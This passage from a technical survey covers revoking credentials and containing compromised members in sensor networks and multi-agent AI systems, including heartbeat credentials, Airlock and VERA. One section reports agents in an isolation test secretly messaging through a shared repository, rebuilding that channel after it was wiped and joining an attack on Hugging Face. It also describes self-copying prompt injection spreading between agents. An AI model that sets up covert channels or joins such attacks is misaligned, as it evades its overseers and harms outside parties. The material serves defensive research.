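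| Time from decision to expulsion | About a minute | Up to 1 day | Up to 2 days |

### Short-lived credentials

Outside sensor networks, a central issuer usually takes the place of the neighbours. Web browsers used to ask an online service whether a certificate was still valid. In *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues called that system "as good as dead" because it slowed down web traffic and had failed to contain recent breaches at certificate authorities. With short-lived certificates, the browser doesn't have to ask, because they expire soon anyway.

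The weakness is that a revoked agent may still be trusted until its membership expires. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes cars that download a week's certificates at a time. The issuer can refuse a revoked car its next batch, but other cars may accept its messages for up to seven days. If the car has three years' worth of certificates, expiry is useless for revocation.

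AI agents use similar credentials, usually called tokens. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a token that the receiver checks entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. The paper suggests tokens that last about five minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a permanent identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. After the permissions lapse, an owner can still trace what the agent did.

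Current systems often lack such limits. According to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), the agent messaging protocol A2A does not enforce token expiry. Some tokens stay valid for hours, and an attacker who copied one could use it to repeat a hotel booking.

Shorter token lifetimes require more frequent renewals. If 1,000 agents each renewed a token every 40 seconds, the issuer would have to answer 25 requests per second. If the issuer failed, all the agents would soon stop.

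### Heartbeats for AI agents

In Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), Deochake replaces these separate renewals with one signed message for a whole group. The protocol is for agents that start other agents. The parent creates a key pair and a credential for each child, and every service or device that the children will use stores the parent's public heartbeat key. After that, the protocol has four steps:

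1. At regular intervals, the parent signs a hash of its public key and the number of the current interval. This heartbeat is the same for every child.
2. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random challenge.
3. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat, and returns both signatures with its credential.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to a child of that parent, and that the child signed the challenge.

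These checks need only the service's clock and the stored key, so they work offline. The check on the credential compares a hash of the parent's public key and the child's name. Anyone could compute this hash, so the service must also verify that the parent issued the credential. Deochake's version for OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, does this as part of the normal token check.

To revoke all its children, the owner stops the parent. The exposure window is then at most

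maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error.

With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of 10 seconds and exact clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. The service accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old. If the parent signs a heartbeat at second 100, the start of interval 10, and then immediately stops, the service accepts that heartbeat until interval 13 ends at second 140. If the parent instead stops just before second 110, the children have only 30 seconds left. A clock that may be wrong by one second raises the limit to 41 seconds.

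Revoking a single child is harder. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child but keep sending them to the others. But all the children get the same heartbeat, so the excluded child can use one that it overhears or gets from another child. The method therefore works against a child that has merely malfunctioned, but not against an attacker who can listen to the others' messages.

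### How the heartbeats performed

In Deochake's timing test with the 40-second limit, a child lost access 39.2 seconds after its parent stopped. In another test, a grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over its 8-second limit.

Deochake also ran five agents that used GPT-4o-mini to work on software, and shut down the agent directing them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake observed after the shutdown. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped, within the 20-second limit. Both groups made about four calls per second until the heartbeats ran out, so the agents with ordinary tokens could have made about 14,000 calls over a full hour.

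In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, again within a 20-second limit. In a separate test, Deochake told an agent to ignore all authentication errors. The agent kept trying after its heartbeats had expired, but all ten attempts failed.

Deochake reports that HBHC shortens the exposure window 90-fold, but that figure compares HBHC's 40-second window with a one-hour token. Compared with the five-minute tokens described above, the reduction is 7.5-fold. The larger benefit may be that the parent signs only one heartbeat per interval, however many children it has.

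Lost heartbeats can lock out honest agents. In a simulation with 100 children, services refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. A child has to miss four heartbeats in a row to lose access, which at 10% loss should happen only 0.01% of the time if losses are independent. The start of the simulation may explain most of the difference between 0.01% and 0.15%, because a child that misses its very first heartbeat has no older one to use.

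These figures assume independent losses, but a broken relay or a jammer blocks many heartbeats in a row. Deochake also simulated agents that pass heartbeats on to randomly chosen others. When each agent forwarded to three others, about 11% of agents were unreachable, and services refused them even when no packets were lost. This problem disappeared when each agent forwarded to five others.

### What heartbeats leave open

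HBHC does not detect compromise, so a parent following an attacker's instructions keeps sending valid heartbeats until someone notices and stops it. The total exposure is the time this takes plus the 40 seconds.

An attacker who steals the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats after the owner has shut the parent down. Services then have to learn over the network that they should reject the key, so the offline guarantee no longer applies. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware, but that might not stop an attacker who controls the parent's software, who could ask the hardware for signatures, as with the secure chips discussed earlier. Unless the hardware limits which intervals it signs for, the attacker could collect heartbeats for future intervals and use them after the shutdown.

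A service accepts old heartbeats for longer if its clock runs slow, and may reject valid ones if its clock runs fast. For devices without a reliable clock, Deochake suggests numbering the heartbeats and accepting only those with a higher number than the last one accepted, up to a limit. But an isolated device can't tell how long a child has been saving an unused heartbeat, so this scheme limits how many heartbeats the child can use, but not when.

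Expired credentials also do not cancel work that a service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a worker that leaves a message in a queue before its owner revokes its token. The queued message can still trigger an action afterwards. In the paper's tests, cancelling the task did not stop an action already scheduled, but a check at the point where the action took effect did.

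### Heartbeats over small radios

Deochake timed the protocol on an Apple M2 workstation, where checking a child's proof, including verifying two signatures, took 0.156 milliseconds. On a TelosB, two verifications would use at least 38 mJ, so about 1,400 checks would use up a day's energy. Each check would use more energy with HBHC's 256-bit keys.

A 168-byte heartbeat is small for a network of computers, but it takes three secured 802.15.4 frames, or four LoRaWAN messages at the slowest settings. More than half of it is unnecessary once the receiver has the parent's public key, because the receiver can compute the hash itself. The remaining 72 bytes, an interval number and a signature, fit into one 802.15.4 frame.

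Sending a heartbeat every 10 seconds is still impractical on these radios. Even in a single frame, heartbeats at that rate would use most of a TelosB's daily energy, as would separate μTESLA key broadcasts. An hourly heartbeat would use less than 1%, even in three frames, but allowing for three missed heartbeats would let a revoked node stay active for up to four hours. The Things Network's daily limit on received messages allows only two full heartbeats a day, which would extend that period to up to two days with the same tolerance.

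HBHC therefore suits the computers that run AI agents better than the battery-powered devices those agents control. Such a device could leave the checks to a mains-powered neighbour, but would then have to trust that neighbour.

### Heartbeats that name the expelled member

Vehicles that exchange road warnings need to exclude individual senders, but the software in a hostile vehicle can ignore any message telling it to stop sending. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) solves this with periodic messages, called heartbeats, that list the identities the authority wants to revoke. Each vehicle has a protected chip that signs its messages and reads the heartbeats. If the chip finds one of its identities on the list, it stops signing.

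The vehicle's other software could withhold heartbeats from the chip. To guard against this, the chip takes the time only from heartbeats and includes that time in every message it signs. If it gets no new heartbeats, its clock stops, and other vehicles soon reject its messages as too old.

The exposure window is at most twice the permitted message age. If that age is 30 seconds, the last message the chip can sign carries the time of the revocation, and receivers accept it for 30 seconds by their own clocks. Those clocks may be up to 30 seconds behind, so the window can last up to 60 seconds. Scopelliti and colleagues proved the underlying properties with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. The guarantee does not need a trusted clock in the vehicle, but it fails if an attacker extracts the chip's keys and signs messages with any timestamp.

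An identity has to stay on the list only until the maximum permitted message age has passed, so the list stays short, unlike KeyRev's. If a chip later receives a message dated too far ahead of its own clock, it revokes itself, because it has probably missed heartbeats.

Scopelliti and colleagues simulated 400 vehicles, a tenth of them hostile. Each heartbeat had a 40% chance of being lost and a 40% chance of arriving late. Hostile vehicles that withheld every heartbeat naming them stayed active for a median of 32 seconds, and 99% of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. No honest vehicle dropped out permanently.

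The bandwidth needed was about 12 kbps in the worst case. A TelosB link could carry this if its radio stayed on, but this bandwidth is more than twice LoRaWAN's fastest basic rate. Allowing messages to be 15 minutes old reduces traffic and makes the system more tolerant of poor coverage, but extends the exposure window to half an hour.

### When silencing honest members does more harm

All these methods fail closed, meaning that a member loses access if renewal stops for any reason. Deochake considers this the right default when a rogue agent could do irreversible harm, but acknowledges that freezing all honest agents after 40 seconds without heartbeats would be unacceptable for some critical work.

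The better choice depends partly on how many of the disconnected members the owner actually wanted to expel. Let p be their share. Failing closed does less harm only if leaving one of them active would be more than

(1 − p)/p

times as harmful as silencing one honest member for the same period. If an outage cuts off 10,000 nodes and the owner has revoked ten of them, the ratio is 999. In a household with four agents, one of them revoked, it is only 3. Members whose compromise nobody has noticed don't count towards p, because they would have received renewals anyway.

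In the forest network, failing closed could be dangerous. A fire that destroys a few relay nodes would stop renewals from reaching the sensors behind them, and the network would start ignoring those sensors just when it needed their readings. It would be safer to keep accepting readings from sensors with expired membership and mark those readings as less reliable. A revoked sensor could send a false reading, but the owner can compare it with others nearby. Failing closed makes more sense for an agent that can unlock a door, because one wrong command may let a burglar in, and the residents can use a key during an outage. The device that carries out a command is therefore in a better position than the issuer to decide how old a credential may be.

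If devices fail open, a revoked member gains by blocking the network, but if they fail closed, an attacker can silence honest members by blocking their heartbeats. Scopelliti and colleagues argue that failing closed adds little to the harm from jamming, because a jammed vehicle cannot communicate anyway. That is true when heartbeats and ordinary messages use the same radio. But if an agent controls a heating system over a local cable and gets its heartbeats over the internet, blocking the internet connection would stop work that could otherwise continue.

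Placing the parent in the same building avoids this problem. In HearthNet, for example, the Mac mini could send heartbeats to the other agents while the broadband was down. Until the connection returned, the owner could stop the Mac mini only by hand, and the other agents would stay active as long as it kept sending heartbeats.

The parent can also sign several heartbeats in advance to cover an expected outage. In Deochake's simulation with 10% loss, a supply of three heartbeats reduced false refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. But the children can also use these heartbeats after a shutdown, which extends the exposure window from 40 seconds to as much as 70. Sending each heartbeat over two separate routes achieved the same reduction without extending the window, as long as the routes did not fail together.

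*Vouchsafe* (2026) takes the opposite approach for devices that work offline. A device keeps accepting a credential until it receives a signed revocation record or the credential reaches its expiry date, if the issuer set one. A lost connection therefore doesn't end an honest member's membership, but it can let a revoked member stay active indefinitely.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests another way to limit the damage: allowing an agent only a fixed number of operations. An agent with permission for 20 operations could continue through a long outage if it worked slowly. A compromised agent could use all 20 within seconds, but could then do no more. The device that carries out the operations has to keep the count, since a compromised agent could lie about it. If several devices accept the same permission and cannot communicate, each might allow all 20.

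## Limiting the damage of members not yet expelled

A network can revoke only the members it has identified, and it often identifies them late or not at all. Other nodes may never accuse a captured node that forwards packets and reports plausible readings. Even after the network decides to revoke an agent, heartbeats can leave it active for 40 seconds, and an order may take days to reach a node out of contact. Containment limits what a compromised member can do while it remains in the network.

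### Dropping false reports on the way

In the forest network, a single captured node could report a nonexistent fire with a valid MAC, and every relay on the route would use energy forwarding the report. *Statistical En-Route Filtering of Injected False Data in Sensor Networks* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2005) proposes that relays forward a report only if it carries MACs from several nodes.

In their main example, the base station has a pool of 1,000 keys in ten groups of 100. Before deployment, each node receives 50 keys, all from one group. A genuine report then travels as follows:

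1. The nodes that detect an event agree on its place, time and type.
2. Each of them computes a MAC over these details with one of its keys.
3. One node sends a report with five of the MACs, each made with a key from a different group, and the numbers of the keys.
4. Each relay looks for those key numbers among its own. If it holds one of the keys, it recomputes the MAC and drops the report if the two differ. Otherwise it passes the report on.
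5. The base station, which has all the keys, checks all five MACs.

An attacker with one captured node has keys from one group and must invent the other four MACs. A relay's keys come from one of those four groups with a probability of 4/10, and include the particular key with a probability of 1/2. Each relay therefore detects the forgery with a probability of 0.2. In general, if a report needs T MACs, the attacker has keys from c groups, each node holds k keys and the pool has N, the probability is

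p = (T − c)k/N,

and the share of false reports dropped within h hops is 1 − (1 − p)^h. For one captured node, this is 67% after five hops and 89% after ten. In a simulation with 340 nodes and a route of about 100 hops, relays dropped about 80% within ten hops, and no false report got halfway to the base station.

Five full MACs and their key numbers take 46 bytes. Ye and colleagues reduce this to about 14 by shortening the MACs or combining them into one compact string. Their energy model predicts savings of more than 80% when an attacker sends many false reports, but when false reports are rarer than genuine ones, the extra bytes use more energy than the filter saves. The extra bytes matter less on a TelosB that has to wake its neighbours, because sending them takes only about 3% as much energy as the wake-up. The filter catches fewer false reports that start close to the base station,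 because they pass few relays, but the base station still rejects them.

The protection ends when the attacker has keys from five groups. An attacker who captures nodes at random needs six or seven on average, and they can be anywhere in the network because the keys are not tied to a location. Requiring more MACs raises this number, but then more honest nodes must detect each event. With five MACs, six or seven honest nodes are already needed on average, because their keys must also cover five groups, so a small fire detected by only three sensors would go unreported.

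A captured node can also suppress a genuine report by contributing a false MAC. Relays would drop about 79% of such reports over 30 hops, and the base station would reject the rest. Ye and colleagues leave this attack to later work. They also do not try to identify the compromised node, so filtering limits the damage but does not help the network expel it.

### Averaging that ignores extremes

Filtering helps against invented events, but a captured node can also distort a value that the nodes compute together, such as the average temperature. If each node repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values, the network gradually agrees on one number. But a single node that never changes its value can pull all the others to that value.

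LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule called W-MSR that prevents this. Each node assumes that at most F of its neighbours are lying. In every round, it does the following:

1. It sorts its neighbours' values.
2. It discards the F largest values among those above its own. If there are fewer than F above its own, it discards all of them.
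3. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose that a node has the value 20, its neighbours send 19, 20, 21, 22 and 90, and F is 1. The node discards 19 and 90, then averages its own value with the remaining 20, 21 and 22. With equal weights, it gets 20.75. Without the rule, it would get 32.

The rule guarantees that honest nodes' values never leave the range in which they started, however the nodes are connected. If a liar's value survives the trimming, it must lie between two honest values. Whether the honest nodes also reach agreement depends on the connections. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, with at most F liars in a fixed network, agreement is certain if and only if one of these conditions is true for every pair of separate groups of nodes:

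- In at least one of the groups, every node has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group.
- In the two groups combined, at least F + 1 nodes have that many neighbours outside their own group.

A network can have many independent routes and still fail to reach agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group, and an attacker would have to remove five nodes to split the network. But if one group starts at 15, the other starts at 25 and F is 2, each node discards both values from the other group as extremes, so the groups never agree even though no node sends false values.

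An owner who can choose the links can easily build a network that satisfies the condition. For F = 2, the owner can start with five nodes all linked to one another and connect each additional node to at least five existing ones. In a forest, the terrain and the radio range determine most links, and LeBlanc and colleagues know of no efficient way to check whether an arbitrary network meets the condition.

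*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) gives a computer-checked proof of the result. It also reports imprecise wording in the main theorem and several gaps in the original proof.

The arithmetic is simple enough for any sensor node, but agreement takes many rounds. If it took 100 rounds, a TelosB would use about 0.5 J, or 1% of its daily energy, to send its values, and more to receive those of its neighbours. In a simulation with 14 nodes, random link failures slowed agreement but did not prevent it.

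Under W-MSR, a compromised sensor can still steer the agreed value within the range of the honest sensors' starting values. If those values lie between 15 and 25 degrees, a sensor that always reports 25 may pull the agreed value up to 25. W-MSR also discards correct readings that are extreme. A sensor beside a new fire might correctly report 90 degrees, and its neighbours would ignore it. W-MSR is therefore better suited to quantities that should be nearly the same everywhere, such as a shared clock correction, than to detecting rare events.

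### Blocking a node's radio from outside

Filtering and trimmed averaging require every honest node to run extra software. *Air Dominance in Sensor Networks* (Wilhelm, Martinovic and colleagues, 2013) instead describes separate devices, called guardians, that protect unmodified nodes. A guardian listens to all 802.15.4 traffic in range and compares each packet with a list of rules while the packet is still in the air. If a rule forbids the packet, the guardian transmits a short burst of interference. The receiving node then finds an incorrect checksum and discards the packet.

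A full frame lasts about 4 milliseconds. The guardian reacts within 39 microseconds, so it can wait for the last byte of content before deciding. Its burst lasts only 26 microseconds. In experiments at up to 18 metres, guardians blocked 99.9% of unauthorised packets without disturbing legitimate traffic.

Guardians, which block packets according to the owner's rules, could shorten the time the network stays exposed after a revocation. If the owner adds a rule against the revoked node, they can block its packets even to nodes that were asleep when the revocation order went out. The revoked node could impersonate another node, but with pairwise keys its neighbours would then reject its messages.

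One packet in 1,000 still gets through. This hardly matters if the attacker needs a steady flow of traffic, for example to distort an average or exhaust batteries, but it matters much more for a door lock that opens on a single command. If each packet independently has a 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends the command 1,000 times, which takes a few seconds, has a 63% chance of opening the lock. The lock would need its own protection against repeated attempts.

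Coverage is the larger obstacle outdoors. A guardian must be close enough to detect the attacker's signal, and its interference must be strong enough at the receiving node to spoil it. An attacker very close to its target may overpower the interference. If 18 metres were the practical range, one guardian would cover about 1,000 square metres, and a square kilometre of forest would need more than 1,000 of them. Guardians also need their own power supply because they must listen constantly. Wilhelm and colleagues built theirs from laboratory software radios. The method is more practical in a house or factory, where a few guardians with mains power could cover all the devices.

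Guardians must also be able to read the part of the packet that a rule refers to. Addresses in 802.15.4 packets are normally unencrypted, but a guardian needs the network's keys to check encrypted content. An attacker who took over that guardian would get those keys.

### Making influence cost tokens

Robots in a swarm move around, so they cannot rely on fixed neighbours or on guardians in fixed places. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) limits each robot's influence by making it spend tokens to submit an estimate. The robots drove around on a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. A program shared by all the robots rejected estimates that were too far from the others and rewarded the senders of accepted ones. Every robot also received a basic income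 in tokens, but at longer and longer intervals, so robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out.

The robots kept the accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can alter. Most digital-currency blockchains used to require heavy computation, but this one only required a majority of the robots, chosen in advance, to agree on each new entry.

In tests with 24 real robots, up to nine of them always reported that no tiles were white. A plain average would have been wrong by about nine percentage points with nine such robots, but the median error with tokens stayed below 2.2 points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below three points. Agreement took less than twice as long with 120 robots as with eight when the floor area grew in proportion to the number of robots. Faulty robots delayed agreement because the others needed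 more time to collect enough valid estimates.

The scheme can also reduce the influence of honest robots. In one long simulation, two of the 18 honest robots sent poor estimates at the start, when they had seen few tiles, and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run.

Small sensor nodes could not support these accounts. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, each robot sent 72.5 MB, which would use about a week's worth of a TelosB's energy. The record grew to 73.6 MB, nearly 50 times the program memory of the largest nRF54L15, and was still growing steadily. The robots had Raspberry Pi computers with 16 GB memory cards, so the scheme suits edge agents better.

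Strobel and colleagues warn that smarter robots could get around the scheme's rules. For example, a hostile robot might report honestly for hours to build up tokens, then spend them on false estimates at a critical moment. The scheme also assumes fixed membership. If anyone can add robots, an attacker could register many identities and collect the basic income for each.

### Why rules for numbers do not work for text

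AI agents mostly exchange text, and trimmed averaging has no direct equivalent for text. A node can sort numbers, discard the extreme values and average the rest, which keeps the result within the range of the values it kept. It can't sort or average messages such as "turn on the lamp in room 2" and "cancel the 10 o'clock booking". A program could measure how similar messages are and discard the unusual ones, but "unlock the door" and "do not unlock the door" are similar sentences with opposite effects. The unusual message may also be the only correct one, for example when only one sensor is close enough to a fire to detect it.

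Text can also change how the receiver treats other messages. In W-MSR, a neighbour that sends 90 can affect the average but not the rule for computing it. A language model that reads "ignore the other agents' reports" may then ignore them. W-MSR's guarantee that a liar's influence stays within the honest range therefore has no counterpart for language models, because they receive data and possible instructions through the same channel.

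The assumption that there are at most F liars is also less likely to hold, because one corrupted record can mislead every agent that reads it, as in the voting example. For the same reason, requiring five agents to vouch for a message, as in en-route filtering, would help only if they had obtained the information independently.

Trimmed averaging works when agents answer with a number. If seven agents each propose a room temperature, an ordinary program can discard the extremes and set the heating to the average of the rest. This protects the heating from a minority of misled agents, but the agents may still mislead one another if they read each other's messages.

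### When one AI agent misleads another

Hostile text can spread between AI agents without weakening, whereas a false sensor reading loses influence each time honest nodes average it with their own readings. In 2024, researchers demonstrated instructions that made an agent copy them into its output, so that the next agent to read that output did the same.

Agents can also draw one another into harmful behaviour without an outside attacker. Zhan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents in a cybersecurity test were supposed to be isolated from one another. They all had valid credentials for a shared software repository and used it to exchange messages. The monitoring system detected this, but nobody recognised how serious it was, so the test continued. OpenAI later stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had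 set up a replacement, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Removing the channel was not enough while new agents could create another.

Whether isolation can keep up with such spread depends on how many others each agent misleads first. A standard model of epidemics calls this average R. If a compromised agent misleads λ others per minute and the owner isolates each one after τ minutes, then

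R = λτ.

Let R be the average number of other agents that a compromised agent misleads before it is isolated. If R is below 1, the spread dies out, and one compromised agent leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R), including itself. Suppose that detection is immediate and isolation relies on heartbeats that expire after 40 seconds. If each compromised agent misleads one other per minute, R is 0.67 and the average total is three. At two per minute, R is 1.33, and the spread can continue until few uncompromised agents are left. Any delay in detection raises R further.

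The model assumes that agents mislead one another one at a time. A shared calendar does not fit, because 50 agents might read a bad entry within seconds, long before anyone could isolate them. In that case it is more effective to withhold the entry and then find the agents that have already read it.

### Tracing who has read the bad data

Several defences published in 2025 and 2026 act on the agent where the problem started. G-Safeguard (2025) cuts a flagged agent's future links to others, GUARDIAN (2025) isolates the flagged agent, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) filters unverified claims at their source. None of these measures stops agents that have already read the bad output. Airlock, the system by Zhan and colleagues, traces those agents and blocks their actions in four steps:

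1. A program on each computer handles every message and device command, and records what each agent has read. Agents have no device passwords of their own, so they cannot bypass it.
2. A central coordinator combines these records into a graph that links each output to the agents that used it.
3. When an alert identifies a bad output, the coordinator follows the links forward to find all the work that depends on it.
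4. It orders the programs on the affected computers to hold that work or to withdraw specific permissions.

The default response is full quarantine, which pauses every affected agent. A more selective response is to find the set of restrictions that keeps bad data from reaching any protected action, such as a device command, with the least disruption to other work. The set can include only restrictions that can take effect in time. Because agents keep working while orders travel, the coordinator first places temporary holds, then releases the ones it does not need after every computer has confirmed.

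Zhan and colleagues prove that no protected action based on the bad data can happen after the coordinator confirms containment. They assume that every action passes through Airlock's programs and that the alert identifies the true source. The proof does not cover actions taken before confirmation. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests.

Those tests used seven workflows, each with seven simple programs in place of language models, on three sites. The researchers built their own versions of the earlier defences and gave every method the same correct alert. The table shows how many of 54 runs had no wrong protected action after the alert, and how much of the unaffected work at risk was completed without being repeated.

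| Response to the alert | Runs without a wrong action | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the source's output, as in *From Spark to Fire* | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the agent's future links, as in G-Safeguard | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the agent's team, based on GUARDIAN | 15 | 99% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Stop every task downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
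| Airlock, selective | 54 | 100% |

The three earlier approaches did badly because other agents had often read the bad output before the alert. The comparison does not test how well those approaches' own detectors would have prevented this. Commercial tools had similar problems. In separate tests, cancelling the faulty agent with A2A's own controls prevented wrong actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 runs but lost all the work.

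The selective response usually performed less well than the table suggests. When Zhan and colleagues compared matching runs, the selective response kept only 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. It had a clear advantage only when affected agents constantly started new tasks, keeping 100% of the work compared with 54%. Full quarantine also needed fewer than half as many control messages, so it is a reasonable default for a small system.

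In the meeting-room experiment, where real language models controlled the lamps, neither full quarantine nor the selective response allowed a wrong command or announcement after the alert. When the root planner had read the corrupted booking, full quarantine left all six of a user's questions unanswered. The selective response kept the assistant running, and the assistant answered five of the six correctly.

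### Where Airlock fails

Keeping an agent running is less useful if it has already stored bad data. In another test, a household assistant read a corrupted device schedule and saved it to memory. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, when it had already sent seven wrong lamp commands. The selective response blocked all later ones, but the assistant still gave about 33 answers based on the bad schedule and no correct ones. Airlock let these answers through because the test setup did not mark answers as protected. Full quarantine prevented the wrong answers by stopping the assistant. Airlock cannot repair an agent's memory, so the owner would have to restore an earlier copy.

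An alert that identifies only a symptom is harder to handle. Zhan and colleagues tested this in 36 runs by reporting an affected output further down the chain. Airlock ranked the true source second every time, behind the reported output, and started containment from that output. This prevented all wrong actions in 27 runs. In the other nine, the source had also fed other branches of the workflow, which Airlock missed. Treating every possible source as suspect would catch more of these cases but also stop more honest work.

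Airlock marks work as affected if an agent has received bad data, even if the data made no difference. In a trial with three coding agents, it marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board because of three outdated texts. An agent that read a bad document to correct it also became suspect, so a person would have to clear the corrected version.

The most serious failure was that Airlock scaled poorly. With 63 agents, the coordinator could not process the records fast enough. When these agents ran on 63 simulated sites, the records typically arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. Airlock did not confirm containment in any of 22 runs with 16, 32 or 63 sites, and all but one run had at least one wrong action after the alert. It never wrongly reported success or released a hold too early, but it could not stop actions whose records had not yet arrived. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the coordinator's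 work among several machines. They put the practical limit of the current version at about ten agents on three computers, which is enough for a household such as HearthNet's but far short of a network of thousands.

The recording also takes time. Passing a small task from one agent to another took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 under A2A. But total running times for whole workflows stayed within 8.5% of A2A's, because the agents spent most of their time on other work. On battery-powered nodes, sending a record of every message to a coordinator would use far more energy than sending the messages themselves if the records had to cross many hops.

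Zhan and colleagues also exclude agents that deliberately attack Airlock itself. Airlock covers prompt injection as long as the misled agent keeps using the recorded channels. An agent that found another way to communicate, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did, could spread bad data without leaving links for the coordinator to follow.

Airlock also requires one owner who can install its programs on every computer involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish systems under one owner's control from those in which several organisations agree on common rules, and from open networks with no central authority. They warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If a household agent passes a bad booking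 to a hotel's agent, the household's coordinator can block further messages, but it cannot find out which of the hotel's agents have read the booking or stop them from acting on it.

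## Withdrawing authority that AI agents have passed on

A sensor node holds a fixed set of keys, so its influence mostly ends once the other nodes delete or refuse them. An AI agent can start other agents, lend them some of its permissions and leave tasks running with outside services. If the owner cancels the first agent's credential, the agents it started may still have valid credentials of their own, and the tasks may keep running. The owner then has to work out what else should lose access and stop the work already under way.

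### Deciding who loses access

Suppose a heating agent, A, and a security agent, B, each allow a maintenance agent, C, to read a household's device logs. C has passed this permission on to a repair company's agent, D. The owner tells A to withdraw its permission. C still has B's permission, so neither C nor D should lose access.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this reasoning into a general rule. They draw permissions as a graph in which each agent is a point and each permission is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. The arrows start from roots, which are sources of authority that everyone has agreed to trust. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If reach(G) is the set of agents that paths from the roots can reach in graph G, withdrawing permission e should cut off the agents in

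reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

which are those that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example, this set is empty. If B had never authorised C, the set would contain both C and D.

A simpler rule, called a cascade, cuts off the agent that received the withdrawn permission and every agent below it. This works when each agent has only one source of authority, but here it would wrongly remove C and D. A system that tracks only the household's own agents can instead remove too few agents. If A were C's only source of authority, such a system would cut off C but miss D at the repair company.

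Liu and colleagues tested the rules on agent workflows built with LangGraph, an agent development framework. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, then replayed withdrawals against the 500 recorded traces. In all 320 cases where the affected agent had a second source of authority, VERA's rule kept the agent and the cascade cut it off. The repetitions were identical by design, so these amount to 16 different cases. Across 1,960 withdrawals of every kind, the cascade cut off exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time, and a rule confined to one organisation did so 49.0% of the time.

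When a single permission was withdrawn in randomly generated graphs, a cascade wrongly cut off an average of 5.9 out of 100 agents in the smallest graphs and 79.7 out of 2,000 in the largest, or about 4% to 6% of all agents. Liu and colleagues present these graphs as stress tests, not as estimates of how often agents share helpers in practice. They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 existing LangGraph applications, and 31 of the 47 contained a component that at least two others could call. This suggests that sharing is common, although the extracted graphs show how programs pass on work, not who authorised whom.

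When several permissions are withdrawn at once, a program must calculate their combined effect. If A and B both withdraw their permission from C, a program that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately will leave C and D active, because neither withdrawal alone affects anyone. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 random sets of two to four withdrawals, and separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. An owner is most likely to withdraw many permissions together after a serious compromise, when such a mistake would do the most harm.

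VERA's rule is for ending one permission. It would be the wrong response if an attacker had taken over C, because B's permission would keep the attacker in the system. The owner would have to revoke C's keys or every permission leading to C. The same applies if C read hostile text while working for A, because C may still have that text in memory when it works for B. The rule is also only suitable when one source of authority is enough. If C needed approval from both A and B, losing either should end C's authority.

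### Proving the result to another organisation

The repair company may not want to rely on the household's word about which agents have lost access. With VERA, the household can send it signed evidence:

- For each agent that keeps its authority, a path of signed permissions from a root.
- For each agent that loses it, a complete list of the permissions that agent had accepted, signed by its own organisation.
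- A signed list of all the agents that had authority before the withdrawal.

The company checks that every agent on the third list is in exactly one of the first two groups. It also checks that the agents losing authority have no remaining permissions except those they gave one another. Without the signed list of accepted permissions, a dishonest sender could leave out B's permission and make C appear to have lost its authority. The VERA prototype rejected all 40 attempts to do this.

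Checking the evidence took 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000, and nearly all of that time was spent verifying signatures. The evidence was about a third smaller than the full signed graph.

Liu and colleagues leave delivery of the revocation outside VERA's scope. VERA determines what a revocation order should contain but provides no way to get it past a jammed link or to a sleeping device, and its result is correct only for the withdrawals that have reached the receiver.

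### Stop commands that do not stop everything

In an emergency, an owner is more likely to press a stop button than to work through a graph of permissions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what stop, timeout and approval controls do in six frameworks for building agents. The main tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework.

| Framework | Other actions run while one awaits approval | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
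|---|---|---|---|
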